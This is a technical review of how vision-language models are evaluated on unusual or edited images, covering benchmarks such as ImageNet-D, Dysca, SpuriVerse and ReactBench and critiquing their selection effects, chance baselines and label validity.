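Suppose LLaVA sided with ViT-L/14 on a share q of the images and guessed on the rest. Its accuracy would be

(1 − q) / 2,

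and 36.28% corresponds to q = 27%. If LLaVA was right about all the other images instead of guessing, q would be 64%.

The order of the names could matter too. The question template lists the true class first, and Zhang and colleagues don't mention swapping the order. A model that tends to choose the second name would also score below 50%. Asking each question in both orders would reveal this.

The wrong option also makes the comparison with ImageNet uneven. It is always ViT-L/14's first choice on ImageNet-D, but usually its second choice on ImageNet, because the model classifies about three-quarters of those photographs correctly. Some of the drop in accuracy on ImageNet-D therefore comes from harder questions.

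LLaVA scored below chance even without unusual materials. It scored 41.43% on ordinary ImageNet photographs that fooled the same surrogate models, while MiniGPT-4 scored 65.22%.

Selection applies to all three attributes, however, so it doesn't directly explain why LLaVA did 17 points worse on materials than on backgrounds. The wrong options may be harder to rule out for materials. A background often suggests an object that isn't in the picture, such as a tennis racket when the background is a badminton court, and LLaVA may be able to reject that option. A strange material may make the object itself look like something else, such as a ladle that looks like a mixing bowl.

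### LLaVA shares its eyes with a surrogate

Gavrikov and colleagues list CLIP ViT-L/14 with 336-pixel input as the image encoder of both LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT. That model was one of the four surrogates used to choose the images, and a close relative with smaller input images supplied the wrong options. The original LLaVA also has a CLIP encoder, most likely one of these two. So only LLaVA's connecting network and language model were new to the test, although Zhang and colleagues treat LLaVA as a new model that had no part in choosing the images.

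LLaVA's low score is therefore weak evidence that the failures carry over to unseen models. MiniGPT-4's result is better evidence because its encoder, EVA-CLIP, was not a surrogate, though EVA-CLIP was also trained on images and captions.

LLaVA-1.5 shares an encoder with a surrogate, yet it scores almost the same as MiniGPT-4 on both ImageNet and ImageNet-D. On textures and materials it is about 5 points behind, which may be due to the shared encoder or to something else.

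LLaVA-1.5 also chose the right name from two options for 72% of the images, though its CLIP encoder had misclassified all of them when used as a classifier. CLIP classifies an image from a single vector, whereas a vision-language model usually receives many vectors from different parts of the image, which may still contain the information needed to recognise the object. Having only two names to choose from may also help.

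The language model also makes a large difference. The 13B and 34B versions of LLaVA-NeXT have the same encoder and score within a point of each other on ImageNet, yet the 34B version scored 18 points lower on textures. On images with conflicting shape and texture, Gavrikov and colleagues found that the 34B version was 9.9 points less accurate than its encoder alone, while the 13B version was only 0.3 points less accurate. The two versions were trained separately, so the language model's size may not be the reason.

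### Dysca: questions that come with the picture

ImageNet-D tests models on a small selection of hard images. *Dysca*, by a different team (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), is a much larger set, generated without selecting for model failures. It has 617,000 questions covering 20 tasks and 51 styles.

The software first picks a subject, an attribute such as a colour, a background and a style. A template combines them into a prompt, such as "1 orange color owl, on the lawn, watercolor painting", and Stable Diffusion XL generates the image. The software then uses the same choices to write questions and answers:

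- **Multiple choice:** What colour is the owl? There are four options, so guessing gives 25%.
- **True or false:** Is the picture in watercolour style? The team puts guessing at 50%.
- **Free description:** The model describes the picture, and the score is the similarity between its description and the prompt.

The team shuffled the options. When an answer contained no clear letter, software chose the option that needed the fewest single-character edits to match it.

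Cleaning removed nearly 40% of the material. The team used CLIP ViT-L/14 to filter out images that matched their prompts poorly, and dropped questions that the six best models got wrong. Presumably a question was dropped only if all six got it wrong, since none of the tested models scores 100% on the remaining questions. This selection is the opposite of ImageNet-D's, because it removes questions that are hard for strong models.

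Without the pictures, every model scored 32% to 35%, slightly below the 37.5% expected from guessing, so the wording of the questions doesn't reveal the answers.

### Naming a style and confirming it

The preprint *Dysca* (2024) gives accuracy by task. The table shows some of the results in percent, with multiple-choice accuracy first and true-or-false accuracy second.

| Model | Object | Background | Style | Colour |
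|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4, 13B | 61.3 / 51.9 | 48.2 / 51.0 | 56.0 / 44.2 | 54.3 / 50.8 |
| Emu2-Chat | 98.7 / 51.4 | 91.9 / 48.5 | 100 / 47.2 | 95.5 / 52.1 |
| GLM-4V | 99.0 / 98.5 | 94.4 / 95.3 | 100 / 94.9 | 94.7 / 94.5 |
| GPT-4o | 95.2 / 94.3 | 91.2 / 89.5 | 100 / 95.9 | 83.1 / 89.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.8 / 95.8 | 92.0 / 88.2 | 98.9 / 92.4 | 87.2 / 88.4 |

By 2024 the best models already recognised nearly all the objects and styles. Backgrounds and colours were a little harder.

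Emu2-Chat always picked the right style from four options but did no better than guessing on true-or-false questions about style. It could evidently recognize the styles, so the problem lay in how it handled the true-or-false format. Two other models had exactly the same true-or-false score as Emu2-Chat, 47.21%, which suggests that all three gave the same answer to every one of these questions.

LLaVA-1.5 scored 19.7% on true-or-false questions about style, which is below chance, but 72.2% on questions with four options. Misleading pictures could push a score below chance, but so could giving the same answer every time, if that answer was correct for only about a fifth of the questions.

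True-or-false scores on landmarks are multiples of 1/89 for some models, including all five in the table, and of 1/305 for others, including LLaVA-1.5, so the models did not all answer the same questions. Comparisons between the two groups are therefore unreliable.

Style had little effect on accuracy overall. Zhang, Wang and colleagues calculated each model's average score in each of the 51 styles, then the variance of those averages. The variance ranged from 0.8 to 8.5 across models, or a standard deviation of about 1 to 3 points. A few styles could still be difficult despite the low variance, and the team had already removed styles that interfered with the content.

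The team concludes that all the models still struggle, based on overall scores that peak at GLM-4V's 82.09. That score averages the three question types. Across tasks, GLM-4V averaged 96% on multiple choice and 95% on true or false, so its descriptions must have scored only about 55. A correct description can easily score that low if its wording differs from the prompt's, so the overall score is a poor measure of how often GLM-4V misread a picture.

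### Separating the encoder from the language model

Emu2-Chat and GLM-4V have the same type of encoder but different language models, and their overall scores differ by 18 points. Zhang, Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the language model plays a crucial role. But about three-quarters of the gap comes from true-or-false questions, and the two models score nearly the same on multiple choice. GLM-4V's stronger language model seems mainly to have made it better at answering true-or-false questions.

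Another part of Dysca better isolates the effect of the encoder. It tests models on images with tiny pixel changes designed to fool a different model, InstructBLIP, which uses an EVA-CLIP encoder. The score of XComposer-VL, which has the same encoder, fell from 71.4 to 30.3, and that of one version of BLIP2 fell from 65.3 to 32.6. Models with other encoders lost only 1 to 4 points.

Images that fool one encoder can be very hard for other models that use it, and this may affect LLaVA's results on ImageNet-D. One exception is a later version of MiniGPT-4, which lost less than 2 points with the same encoder. The effect should also be weaker in ImageNet-D, because pixel changes aimed at one network are far more specific than a strange material.

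### Do these models rely on texture or shape?

The images with conflicting cues allow a more direct comparison between a vision-language model and its encoder. The usual measure is

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

On this measure, ResNet-50 scored 22% and people scored 96% in the results of Geirhos and colleagues. Gavrikov and colleagues found about 60% for CLIP ViT-L/14 and between 53% and 74% for vision-language models choosing from the list. Adding a language model changed the encoder's shape bias by −9.5 to +7.4 points.

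The team also measured how often each model and its encoder were right or wrong on the same images, using

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

For the 13B version of LLaVA-1.5 and its encoder, κ was 0.735, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. Most, but not all, of the mistakes therefore seem to come from the encoder.

Rewording the question also moved the shape bias of one model, InternVL-Chat 1.1, between 49% and 72%, with little effect on accuracy. For the wording to shift the answers this far, the model's encoder must have passed on information about both shape and texture.

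These percentages are less reliable than they look. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, by Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), points out that a model with 8% shape answers and 2% texture answers has the same shape bias as one with 80% and 20%, though the second recognises far more. Limiting models to a short list of answers also distorts the result. When convolutional networks could choose any ImageNet class, they gave the shape for 4% of the images and the texture for 21%, a shape bias of 16%. With the short list, the same networks gave the shape for 20% of the same images and the texture for 30%, a shape bias of 40%.

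People also had trouble naming the textures. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) adds that the texture images still contain colours and pieces of outline, so a "texture" answer may be based on those instead.

### Materials and newer models

The newest model that Zhang and colleagues tested on ImageNet-D was LLaVA-NeXT. Later tests of materials mostly use computer-rendered objects, which allow exact control over the surface and the light. These tests measure whether a model can match materials, but not whether it can recognise an object made of an unusual material, such as a leather spoon.

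In *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models*, Eppel, Bismut and Strugatski (2025) showed models four pictures and asked which of the last three had the same material as the first. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Model | Only the object changes | Only the background and light change | Both change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96 | 95 | 91 |
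| o4-mini | 92 | 94 | 82 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 86 | 92 | 71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82 | 93 | 66 |
| CLIP, comparing its vectors | 68 | 61 | 42 |
| People | 95 | 98 | 93 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash handled new lighting well but lost 27 points when the object changed too. A test that varies one attribute at a time would have missed most of that weakness.

The team also trained a small network to extract only the material from an encoder's vectors. The two changes together raised CLIP from 42% to 54% and DINOv2, an encoder trained without captions, from 27% to 77%. Comparing whole vectors had missed much of the information in them. This supports the idea that LLaVA-1.5 could use information that CLIP's own classifications missed.

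Models had more trouble recognising a shape when its material, orientation and surroundings all changed. In rendered scenes, o4-mini scored 88% and people scored 97%. The gap also appeared in real photographs of objects coated in materials such as sand, spices or paint, where o4-mini scored 90% and people scored 100%.

By November 2026, the best open model had come close to people at matching materials. In *AppCon-Bench*, Jimenez-Navarro, Serrano and Masia (2026) showed people and models a reference object and two candidates, one made of the same material, and changed either the lighting or the shape. People were right 80.2% of the time, and Qwen3.8, the best of 12 open models, was right 77.0% of the time. Qwen3.8 did slightly better than people when the lighting changed (79.9% against 77.3%) but worse when the shape changed (74.1% against 83.1%). LLaVA-NeXT (listed as LLaVA-1.6) scored 49.9%,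 about the same as guessing.

The question format also affected these results. The models tended to select too many candidates when up to two of six could be correct. When asked only whether two objects had the same material, several models outscored people, but the larger LLaVA-NeXT scored 24.5%. Its agreement with people was no better than chance, so it may again have been repeating one answer.

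Jimenez-Navarro and colleagues suggest that better encoders explain part of the progress, because LLaVA-NeXT relies on CLIP while Qwen3-VL uses a newer design based on SigLIP 2. But the language models and training also changed. Within the Qwen3-VL family, moving from 8 to 32 billion parameters raised accuracy from 65.2% to 72.2%.

Generated pictures with deliberately odd contexts and attributes remain much harder for vision-language models. On one such set, described in *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (Lin, Su and colleagues, 2026), the best commercial model scored about 60% and people 96%.

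## Vision-language models on images that break familiar pairings

Skateboards have wheels, so a vision-language model can correctly answer "yes" without using the image when asked whether a pictured skateboard has wheels. If someone edits the wheels out and the model still answers "yes", it may be relying on the usual pairing of skateboards and wheels instead of what is in the image.

A wrong answer alone is weak evidence of such a learned correlation, because the editor may have left traces of the wheels, the question may be unclear, or the model may be bad at spotting wheels on any skateboard.

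### Starting from mistakes on photographs

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, looked for misleading pairings in a model's existing mistakes. They built their test set, SpuriVerse, in five steps:

1. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered 55,911 multiple-choice questions from existing benchmarks and got 11,225 wrong.
2. GPT-4o then guessed which attribute had caused each error, such as an umbrella that made a sunny scene seem rainy. This produced 1,717 candidates, of which people accepted 194.
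3. For each accepted case, GPT-4o wrote two scene descriptions with the same correct answer, one with the suspected attribute and one without. Here, both scenes would be sunny, but only one would have an umbrella.
4. Stable Diffusion generated ten images from each description, and people checked that the images matched.
5. Three models answered the question for all 20 images. The team kept the case if at least one model scored 30 points or more lower on the images with the attribute.

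This left 124 cases. Each one supplies the original photograph and the ten generated images with the attribute, for a total of 1,364 questions.

GPT-4o's candidates are only a starting point, because its prompt stated that the error was most likely due to a spurious correlation, and people rejected nearly nine in ten of them. The last step is a much better test, but it uses only ten images per group. If the attribute made no difference and a model had a 50% chance of getting each image right, it would still show a gap of at least 30 points in the expected direction about 13% of the time. With three models making independent errors, at least one would do so in about 35% of cases, or 67 of the 194. Chance could therefore explain some of the 124 cases, but not all.

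Only a third of the cases involve objects that often appear together. In 37.1%, the model seems to have described the most eye-catching thing in the picture instead of what the question was about, such as a person jumping in the middle rather than someone sitting in the corner. It could make this mistake without having learned any link between the two.

The table shows accuracy in percent for some of the 15 models the team tested, all from 2025 or earlier. The ordinary questions are a random sample from the same benchmarks.

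| Model | Original photographs | Generated images with the attribute | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 37.9 | 42.6 | 73.1 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 37.1 | 42.9 | 78.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4 | 37.4 | 78.8 |
| o4-mini | 33.1 | 51.5 | 82.0 |
| o3 | 29.0 | 50.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4o | 15.3 | 47.0 | 82.7 |
| Random guessing | 40.7 | 40.7 | 40.7 |

No model beat 37.9% on the original photographs. With only 124 questions, that is not clearly different from guessing.

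All 15 models did better on the generated images than on the photographs. Yang and colleagues suggest that the generated scenes are simpler, because the descriptions contain little besides the answer and the misleading attribute. Selection also contributes to the gap, because the photographs are all ones that GPT-4o had already got wrong. GPT-4o has the largest gap, at 32 points. The other models may also score lower on these photographs because they share GPT-4o's mistakes or because some of the original benchmark's answers are wrong.

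The drop of 30 to 50 points from ordinary questions to questions about generated images does not isolate the attribute's effect either, because the questions themselves differ. The matching images without the attribute would be a better comparison, but the team used them only to select cases.

### Warnings and extra training

Yang and colleagues also tried warning the models that a picture might contain misleading features. The warning raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the generated images from 42.9% to 58.1% and lowered it by only 2 points on ordinary questions, so the model could evidently do better on the generated images than it had without the warning. On the photographs, its accuracy rose from 16.1% to 41.9%, still about chance.

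Further training had a larger effect. The team trained two models on some of the pairings and tested them on photographs of others. Training on generated images raised Qwen2.5-VL 7B's score from 35.2% to 78.4% and Llama 3.2 11B's from 41.6% to 80.0%. Training on the photographs alone, which provide a tenth as many examples, raised the scores to 45.6% and 59.2%, respectively.

The team concludes that the models learned a general skill of ignoring misleading features. But the obvious answer was wrong in every training example, so the models may have just learned to avoid it. That habit would hurt their accuracy on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right, and their accuracy there did fall, by 14 points for Qwen and 17 for Llama. Adding rainy scenes with umbrellas to both the training and test images would help separate the two explanations.

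### Replacing an object's usual companion

In *Causal-HalBench*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) edited photographs to break up objects that often appear together. An edit might replace the fork on a dining table with a toothbrush, for example. The team counted how often objects appeared together and used the model Gemini to choose a suitable replacement from those that rarely appear with the remaining object. Other software outlined the original object and painted in the new one. The set has 757 photographs, 1,387 edited versions and 9,709 questions of the form "Is there a toothbrush in this image?"

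The questions ask about three kinds of object: the companion that should still be there (the table), the new object (the toothbrush), and absent objects that often go with the one removed (perhaps a knife). The team calculates three measures from the accuracies:

- CAC = accuracy on companions in the originals − accuracy on companions in the edited versions
- AAC = accuracy on absent objects in the edited versions − accuracy on absent objects in the originals
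- CHR = 100% − accuracy on new objects

A high CAC suggests that the removed object had helped the model recognise its companion. A high AAC suggests that the removed object had led the model to report things that were not there. The table shows the accuracies in percent for six of the nine models.

| Model | Companion, original | Companion, edited | New object | Absent object, original | Absent object, edited |
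|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT 8B | 90.9 | 86.4 | 93.2 | 81.1 | 82.2 |
| Kimi-VL | 91.0 | 85.6 | 92.6 | 75.2 | 85.4 |
| InternVL2.5 8B | 88.9 | 86.1 | 70.7 | 72.4 | 79.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 70.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 97.6 | 98.1 |
| GPT-4o | 79.1 | 75.5 | 87.6 | 91.0 | 92.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 81.9 | 73.8 | 78.6 | 87.4 | 87.7 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro has the highest CAC of the nine models, at 81.9 − 73.8 = 8.1 points, but its AAC is only 87.7 − 87.4 = 0.3 points. Kimi-VL has the highest AAC, at 10.2 points.

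CHR ranges from 6.8% for LLaVA-NeXT to 29.3% for InternVL2.5, but it has no baseline. Qwen2.5-VL missed 27.3% of the new objects and 30.0% of the companions in the original photographs. Six of the nine models recognised the new objects more often than the companions. A high CHR is therefore not evidence that co-occurrence affects recognition, though these results don't rule out such an effect, because the new objects may be larger or clearer.

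CAC has a different weakness. Xu and colleagues enlarged the masks before editing, and they acknowledge that this kind of editing can damage nearby objects. If the edit covers part of the table, accuracy on tables will fall whatever the new object is. They used CLIP to confirm that the edited region looked more like the new object and less like the old one, but that does not show whether the table is intact. Replacing the fork with another object often seen with tables, such as a spoon, would help to measure the damage.

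A gain in AAC is harder to attribute to damage. A model that became more likely to answer "no" to everything would also get a higher AAC, but Kimi-VL answered "yes" for 92.6% of the new objects, so its 10.2-point gain is fairly good evidence that the original object had been causing false reports.

### Editing out what is common

*ReactBench* sets a numerical threshold for a familiar pairing. Zhou, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ReactBench*, used Visual Genome, a collection of photographs with detailed lists of objects and attributes. For two objects A and B, they calculated

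P(B | A) = C(A and B) / C(A),

where C is the number of photographs. If 500 photographs showed a hot dog and 150 of those also showed mustard, P(mustard | hot dog) would be 0.3. They kept a pair if the objects appeared together at least 50 times and either P(B | A) or P(A | B) was at least 0.2. They chose common attributes in the same way, using the share of an object's appearances in which it had the attribute.

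A conditional frequency of 0.2 is a low threshold for assuming that a model will expect B, although the true frequency may be higher because the lists omit many visible things. The formula also ignores how common B is overall, so an object found in a third of all photographs would meet the threshold with almost any partner.

An image editor then removed one object of the pair, such as the mustard on a hot dog, or changed the common attribute, for instance by replacing a squirrel's soft fur with spiky quills. This produced 1,595 images with an erased object and 639 with a changed attribute. Qwen3-VL 32B had the highest accuracy on both groups, 64.5% on the first and 63.4% on the second. Half the weight of *ReactBench*'s overall score comes from two other tasks, comparing pairs of images and counting crowded objects.

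The questions came in four wordings. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

| Wording | Example | Erased object | Changed attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | What is on the bun? | 57.8 | 67.7 |
| Reminder | Hot dogs usually have mustard. What is on this bun? | 69.3 | 78.1 |
| False premise | What is the texture of the mustard? | 55.6 | 51.1 |
| Absurd contrast | Is there mustard or a bicycle on the bun? | 31.6 | 22.5 |

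Every row uses the same pictures, so the large differences must come from the questions. The correct answer to the absurd question is "neither", but a question that offers two options normally implies that one of them is right, so a person in a hurry might also say "mustard". Zhou and colleagues expected the reminder to mislead the models, but it gave the highest accuracy, perhaps because mentioning what is usual suggests that something is unusual.

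The main results do not include scores for the same questions on the unedited photographs, so it is unclear how much of the difficulty comes from breaking the pairing.

The team also had a language model sort the wrong answers by cause, using the reasoning that the tested models wrote out. For changed attributes, it attributed 49.8% of the wrong answers to stating common knowledge without looking closely at the image. But the instructions for erased objects stated that learned co-occurrence had caused the error and asked only which type it was, so the sorting cannot confirm that cause.

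Some individual answers are more convincing. One vision-language model described a sink's surface as metallic, probably stainless steel, and then gave "white ceramic" as its final answer. It had apparently detected the changed material but reverted to the usual one. The language model classified 13.2% of the errors on changed attributes as this type.

### Faint edits and unclear questions

Generated images do not always show the intended change. In *COCO-Counterfactuals*, Le, Lal and Howard (2023) generated pairs of images from captions that differed in one noun, such as a child holding a remote or a toy, using a method that keeps the rest of the picture similar. Annotators saw each image with both captions and chose the one that fitted better. They chose the intended caption for 79% of the images made from the original wording but only 67% of those made from the changed wording. For 18%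 of the latter, they chose the original caption, so a model's familiar answer would have matched theirs.

Questions can be ambiguous even when the edit is clear. In one *ReactBench* example, a model was asked whether the material of a bird's beak was organic. It reasoned that beaks consist of keratin, answered "yes" and was marked wrong. The model may have ignored an edit to the beak, or it may have taken the question to be about birds in general.

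*Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can count features in modified images. The images include animals with an extra leg and an Adidas-like logo with four stripes instead of three. Five models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered every question about a sample of unmodified images correctly, but averaged 17.05% accuracy when counting in the modified ones. Accuracy was 1% for birds with three legs.

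The bias rate, defined as the share of answers that match the familiar number, such as four legs for a dog, was 75.7%, so about nine in ten wrong answers gave the familiar number. A model that was merely bad at counting would sometimes answer "six" for a five-legged dog instead of nearly always answering "four".

Unclear wording could still contribute to the errors. "How many legs does this animal have?" might be read as a question about dogs in general, although Vo and colleagues also used the plainer "Count the legs of this animal." Removing the background raised accuracy by 21 points. They conclude that the background encourages the familiar answer, but removing it also makes an extra leg easier to see.

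### Ordinary images from the same generator

In most of these comparisons, only the unusual images come from a generator or editor, so differences between generated images and photographs may explain part of the drop.

*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) controlled for this by using the same model, Gemini, to make both the ordinary and the unusual images. For the leg-counting test, Gemini reproduced existing pictures of animals without changing the number of legs. For colours and traffic signs, Gemini generated ordinary versions, such as an orange tiger, and then edited them into unusual ones. Both kinds of image went through the same checks and downscaling.

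Two annotators answered the question for every image without knowing the intended answer, and the team kept an image only if both gave that answer and found the picture clear. The team kept 510 of 936 edited images, including only 36% of those with a changed number of legs. Because of this check, faint edits are unlikely to explain the models' remaining errors.

A large gap remained, with Qwen3-VL 32B counting the legs correctly in 68.2% of the ordinary images and 4.2% of the edited ones. Gemini made both kinds, so the general look of its images cannot account for the 64-point difference. The model also got 93.8% right when counting up to eight circles among other shapes, so an inability to count small numbers does not explain the gap either.

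The control does not cover everything. The unusual tiger went through one more round of editing than the orange one, and adding a leg may leave marks that reproducing a picture does not. A matched edit, such as moving one of a dog's four legs, would test for this. The control is weaker still for the direction an object faces. All the ordinary images show objects facing forwards, backwards, left or right, and all the edited ones show them facing up or down, so the model may just be bad at "up" and "down".

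### Can the model see the evidence?

A model that gives the familiar answer may be unable to detect the extra leg, or it may detect the leg but still answer from what it learned about dogs. Wang and colleagues tried to distinguish these explanations by showing the model solved examples of both ordinary and unusual images before the question, without further training. If the model cannot count legs, 16 examples should not help much, but if its learned associations are overriding the count, the examples should help mainly on the unusual images.

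The results fit the second explanation. Across five tasks, 16 examples raised the accuracy of the largest Qwen3-VL model by 27.2 points on the edited images and 2.9 points on the ordinary ones. The 32B version gained 15.1 points on the edited images and lost 1.6 on the ordinary ones. On edited animals, leg-counting accuracy rose from 4.2% to 35.8% for Qwen3-VL 32B and from 21.3% to 70.1% for Gemma-4 31B.

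The counting figures are not quite consistent, however. Qwen3-VL 32B's overall counting accuracy rose from 33.0% to 53.7%. With 110 edited and 90 ordinary images, that would imply a gain of about 7 points on the ordinary ones, but the team reports a loss of 7. Either way, accuracy improved far more on the edited images.

The team also varied the examples to find out what made them useful. The table shows Qwen3-VL 32B's accuracy (%) on ordinary and edited animals combined.

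| Before the leg-counting question | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No examples | 32.1 |
| 16 examples of counting legs | 54.4 |
| The same, with blank images | 28.4 |
| 16 examples of counting simple shapes | 43.5 |
| 16 examples of naming animals' colours | 34.6 |
| 16 examples of naming traffic signs' shapes | 25.2 |

Blank images lowered accuracy, so the gain did not come from a longer prompt or practice with the answer format. Examples of counting simple shapes helped even though they contained no animals, which suggests that part of the benefit came from clarifying that the task was to count what is visible. This could have overcome an expectation about animals or resolved an ambiguity in the question.

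In a second experiment, the prompt stayed the same, but software blocked the parts of the image representation that most resembled the animal's name, such as "peacock", while the model generated its answer. With no examples, counting accuracy rose from 32.1% to 46.3%, whereas blocking the same number of randomly chosen parts lowered it to 28.2%. Gemma-4 31B improved from 40.9% to 58.8%. The wording of the question therefore cannot explain these gains, and recognising the animal does seem to have caused some of the errors.

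Vo and colleagues found that examples helped very little. Wang and colleagues attributed this to using too few examples with too little variety in their answers. In their own tests, examples helped less for animals with four or five legs than for those with fewer. Examples also did not reliably help with counting 8 to 16 plain shapes, where there is no familiar answer to overcome, and they lowered accuracy for some numbers, such as 10 and 15.

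## Checking that a generated image shows what its label says

When a generator leaves out the object named in its prompt, the image still carries that object's label. For example, if the prompt is for a bench in a swimming pool but the image has no bench, a vision-language model that answers "a swimming pool" is right, but the scoring software marks it wrong because the label is "bench". A table of results doesn't distinguish errors caused by these out-of-class images from real failures.

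Out-of-class images become more common as the attribute change gets stronger, so a base set does not cancel out their effect. Dünkel and colleagues measured this for snow and cartoon style while building CNS-Bench. They started with 2,966 generated images that classifiers recognised before any change. At a strength of 1.5, 92% of the altered versions still clearly showed the class, and at 2.5 only 71% did. Without filtering, images that no longer clearly show the class could account for up to 29 percentage points of the accuracy drop at the strongest setting.

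### How selection concentrates wrong labels

Let π be the share of out-of-class images in a pool and e the share of valid images that a model gets wrong. If every out-of-class image counts as an error, then

out-of-class share of the errors = π / (π + (1 − π) · e).

If 1% of the generated images are out of class (π) and the model misclassifies 5% of the rest (e), out-of-class images make up 0.01 / 0.0595, or about 17%, of the apparent failures. In a pool of 100,000 images, that is 1,000 of 5,950. The share rises further when images are kept only if several models misclassify them, as with ImageNet-D's surrogates.

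*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) gives a more general formula, θ = πc / f, where θ is the share of wrong labels after selection, f is the share of all images that the selection keeps, and c is the share of wrongly labelled images that it keeps. The example above assumes c = 1.

Guo measured the effect on ImageNet's 50,000 test photographs, using new annotations from Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026). *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, the paper that introduced those annotations, found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. Guo's count, which leaves out uncertain cases, is 11.1%.

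| Photographs kept | Share of the set | Wrong labels among them |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 11.1% |
| Those one ResNet-50 gets wrong | About 25% | 28% |
| Those ImageNet-D's four surrogates all get wrong | 10.8% | 41.4% |
| Those 66 classifiers all get wrong | 3.8% | 61% |

The third row implies that the four-surrogate rule keeps about 40% of the wrongly labelled photographs and 7% of the correctly labelled ones. So c can be well below 1, because models sometimes predict a photograph's wrong label. The same could happen with generated images if the generator draws a close relative of the requested class.

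The 41.4% is probably close to the true figure for the control set that Zhang and colleagues made from ImageNet photographs with the same four surrogates. It is slightly below the 44% used earlier to correct CLIP's score on that set, so wrong labels still can't explain most of the drop there. The estimate doesn't apply to ImageNet-D, which consists of generated images that people checked.

Checking the labels can still change the scores a lot. Guo tested 36 other models on the photographs that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers got wrong, and they averaged 22%. The same models averaged 44% on the 444 photographs that two separate relabelling projects agreed showed only the labelled class. Some of that gain may come from leaving out pictures with several objects.

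### What people found when they looked

For ImageNet-D, graduate students checked the images first, and workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then checked a sample. For each image, the workers answered whether they could recognise the named object and whether the object in the picture could be used as the named object. A yes to either question was enough for the image to count as valid. Each task had up to 20 images, including an obvious example of the object, an obvious counterexample and two images that appeared twice. Zhang and colleagues discarded the answers of workers who failed any of these checks. The 679 qualified workers completed 1,540 tasks, with 91.09% agreement.

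The team does not explain exactly what the 91.09% figure measures. In the worst case, the other 8.91% of the images do not match their labels. ResNet-101's accuracy on the valid images would then be 13.9% instead of 12.64%, a small difference. But MiniGPT-4 got only 28% of the images wrong, so mislabeled images could account for almost a third of its errors.

The rule about use makes sense for objects in odd materials, since people can still sit on a leather bench, but it is riskier for kitchen utensils. A measuring cup can serve soup, so a worker might accept a picture of one as a "ladle", and a classifier that answered "measuring cup" would be marked wrong. Workers are not asked in either question whether the classifier's answer also fits.

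Vendrow and colleagues checked the object and the attribute separately for ImageNet\*. Workers saw grids of 48 images and selected every image that showed, for example, a golden retriever or, in a separate task, a beach. Five workers judged each grid, and an image's selection frequency is the share of them who selected it. Workers overlook some valid images, so some grids included ImageNet photographs as a reference point. Workers selected the ImageNet\* images more often than Bing's search results for both the object and the attribute, and filtering with CLIP raised the frequencies further.

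Seven people checked a random sample of 300 images from the finished CNS-Bench set, with two people judging each image. They found three out-of-class images, or 1%, but with a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 2.9%. The sample also has only about 50 images at each strength. If all three out-of-class images were at the highest strength, the rate there would be about 6%, as large as CLIP ViT-B/16's entire accuracy drop at that strength.

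For some images, it is unclear whether the label is correct. The CNS-Bench labelling instructions, for example, told annotators to mark a ladybug without black spots as only partly showing the class. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) reports the share of images people are unsure about as a separate ambiguity score, so these images don't have to count as valid or invalid.

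It also matters whether people check a sample of all the images or only of those that make the model fail. In *DILLEMA* (2025), which edits photographs automatically, crowdworkers found that one of 300 randomly chosen ImageNet edits no longer matched its label. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026), two people judged only images that had changed a classifier's answer. They accepted 11 of 25 handwritten digits, but 80% when the generator stayed closer to typical digits.

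### Realistic pictures of the wrong thing

An image can look convincing and still have the wrong label. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, studied five older generators that search for images that a classifier mislabels. They asked 220 crowdworkers what the images showed. An image counted as valid if people could give it one of the task's labels, and as label-preserving if they chose its original label.

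The difference was largest for photographs of house numbers. People considered 90% of the images from one generator, Sinvad, to be valid, but only 9% of those valid images still showed the original digit. For the rest, the classifier's supposed mistake could have been correct. For ImageNet pictures, the workers could choose the original class, the classifier's answer, another object or no real object. These options let workers indicate that the classifier was right, which the ImageNet-D questions did not.

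Riccio and Tonella also tested two automatic validity checks. Each uses a network that learns to compress and rebuild the classifier's training images, then rejects any new image that it rebuilds poorly. The checks matched human judgments 78% of the time overall. But on ImageNet they accepted every image, including all of Sinvad's. People agreed with each other on ten of the Sinvad images and accepted only six of those. The networks had learned so many small visual features that they could rebuild even an incoherent patchwork. Such checks also can't detect a missing bench, since a picture of a swimming pool without one is still realistic.

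### Filtering with captions and similarity scores

To check that each image showed the right object, Vendrow and colleagues calculated the CLIP similarity between the image and a caption such as "a photo of a plate". They set the threshold for each class at the 20th percentile of real ImageNet photographs, so one in five real photographs would fail. Of the generated base images, 92.6% passed, which suggests that they match the class captions better than real photographs do, as measured by CLIP. To check for the attribute, the team set a second threshold by looking at images with different scores and choosing the lowest score at which all of them showed the attribute.

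For Spawrious, Lynch and colleagues used a model to caption each image and kept the image if the caption contained a keyword such as "dog". This removes empty landscapes but does not check the breed, which is the label, so a labrador generated from a corgi prompt would pass. A classifier's high accuracy on new images from the same generator would not rule out such errors either, because the classifier can learn a mistake that the generator makes consistently.

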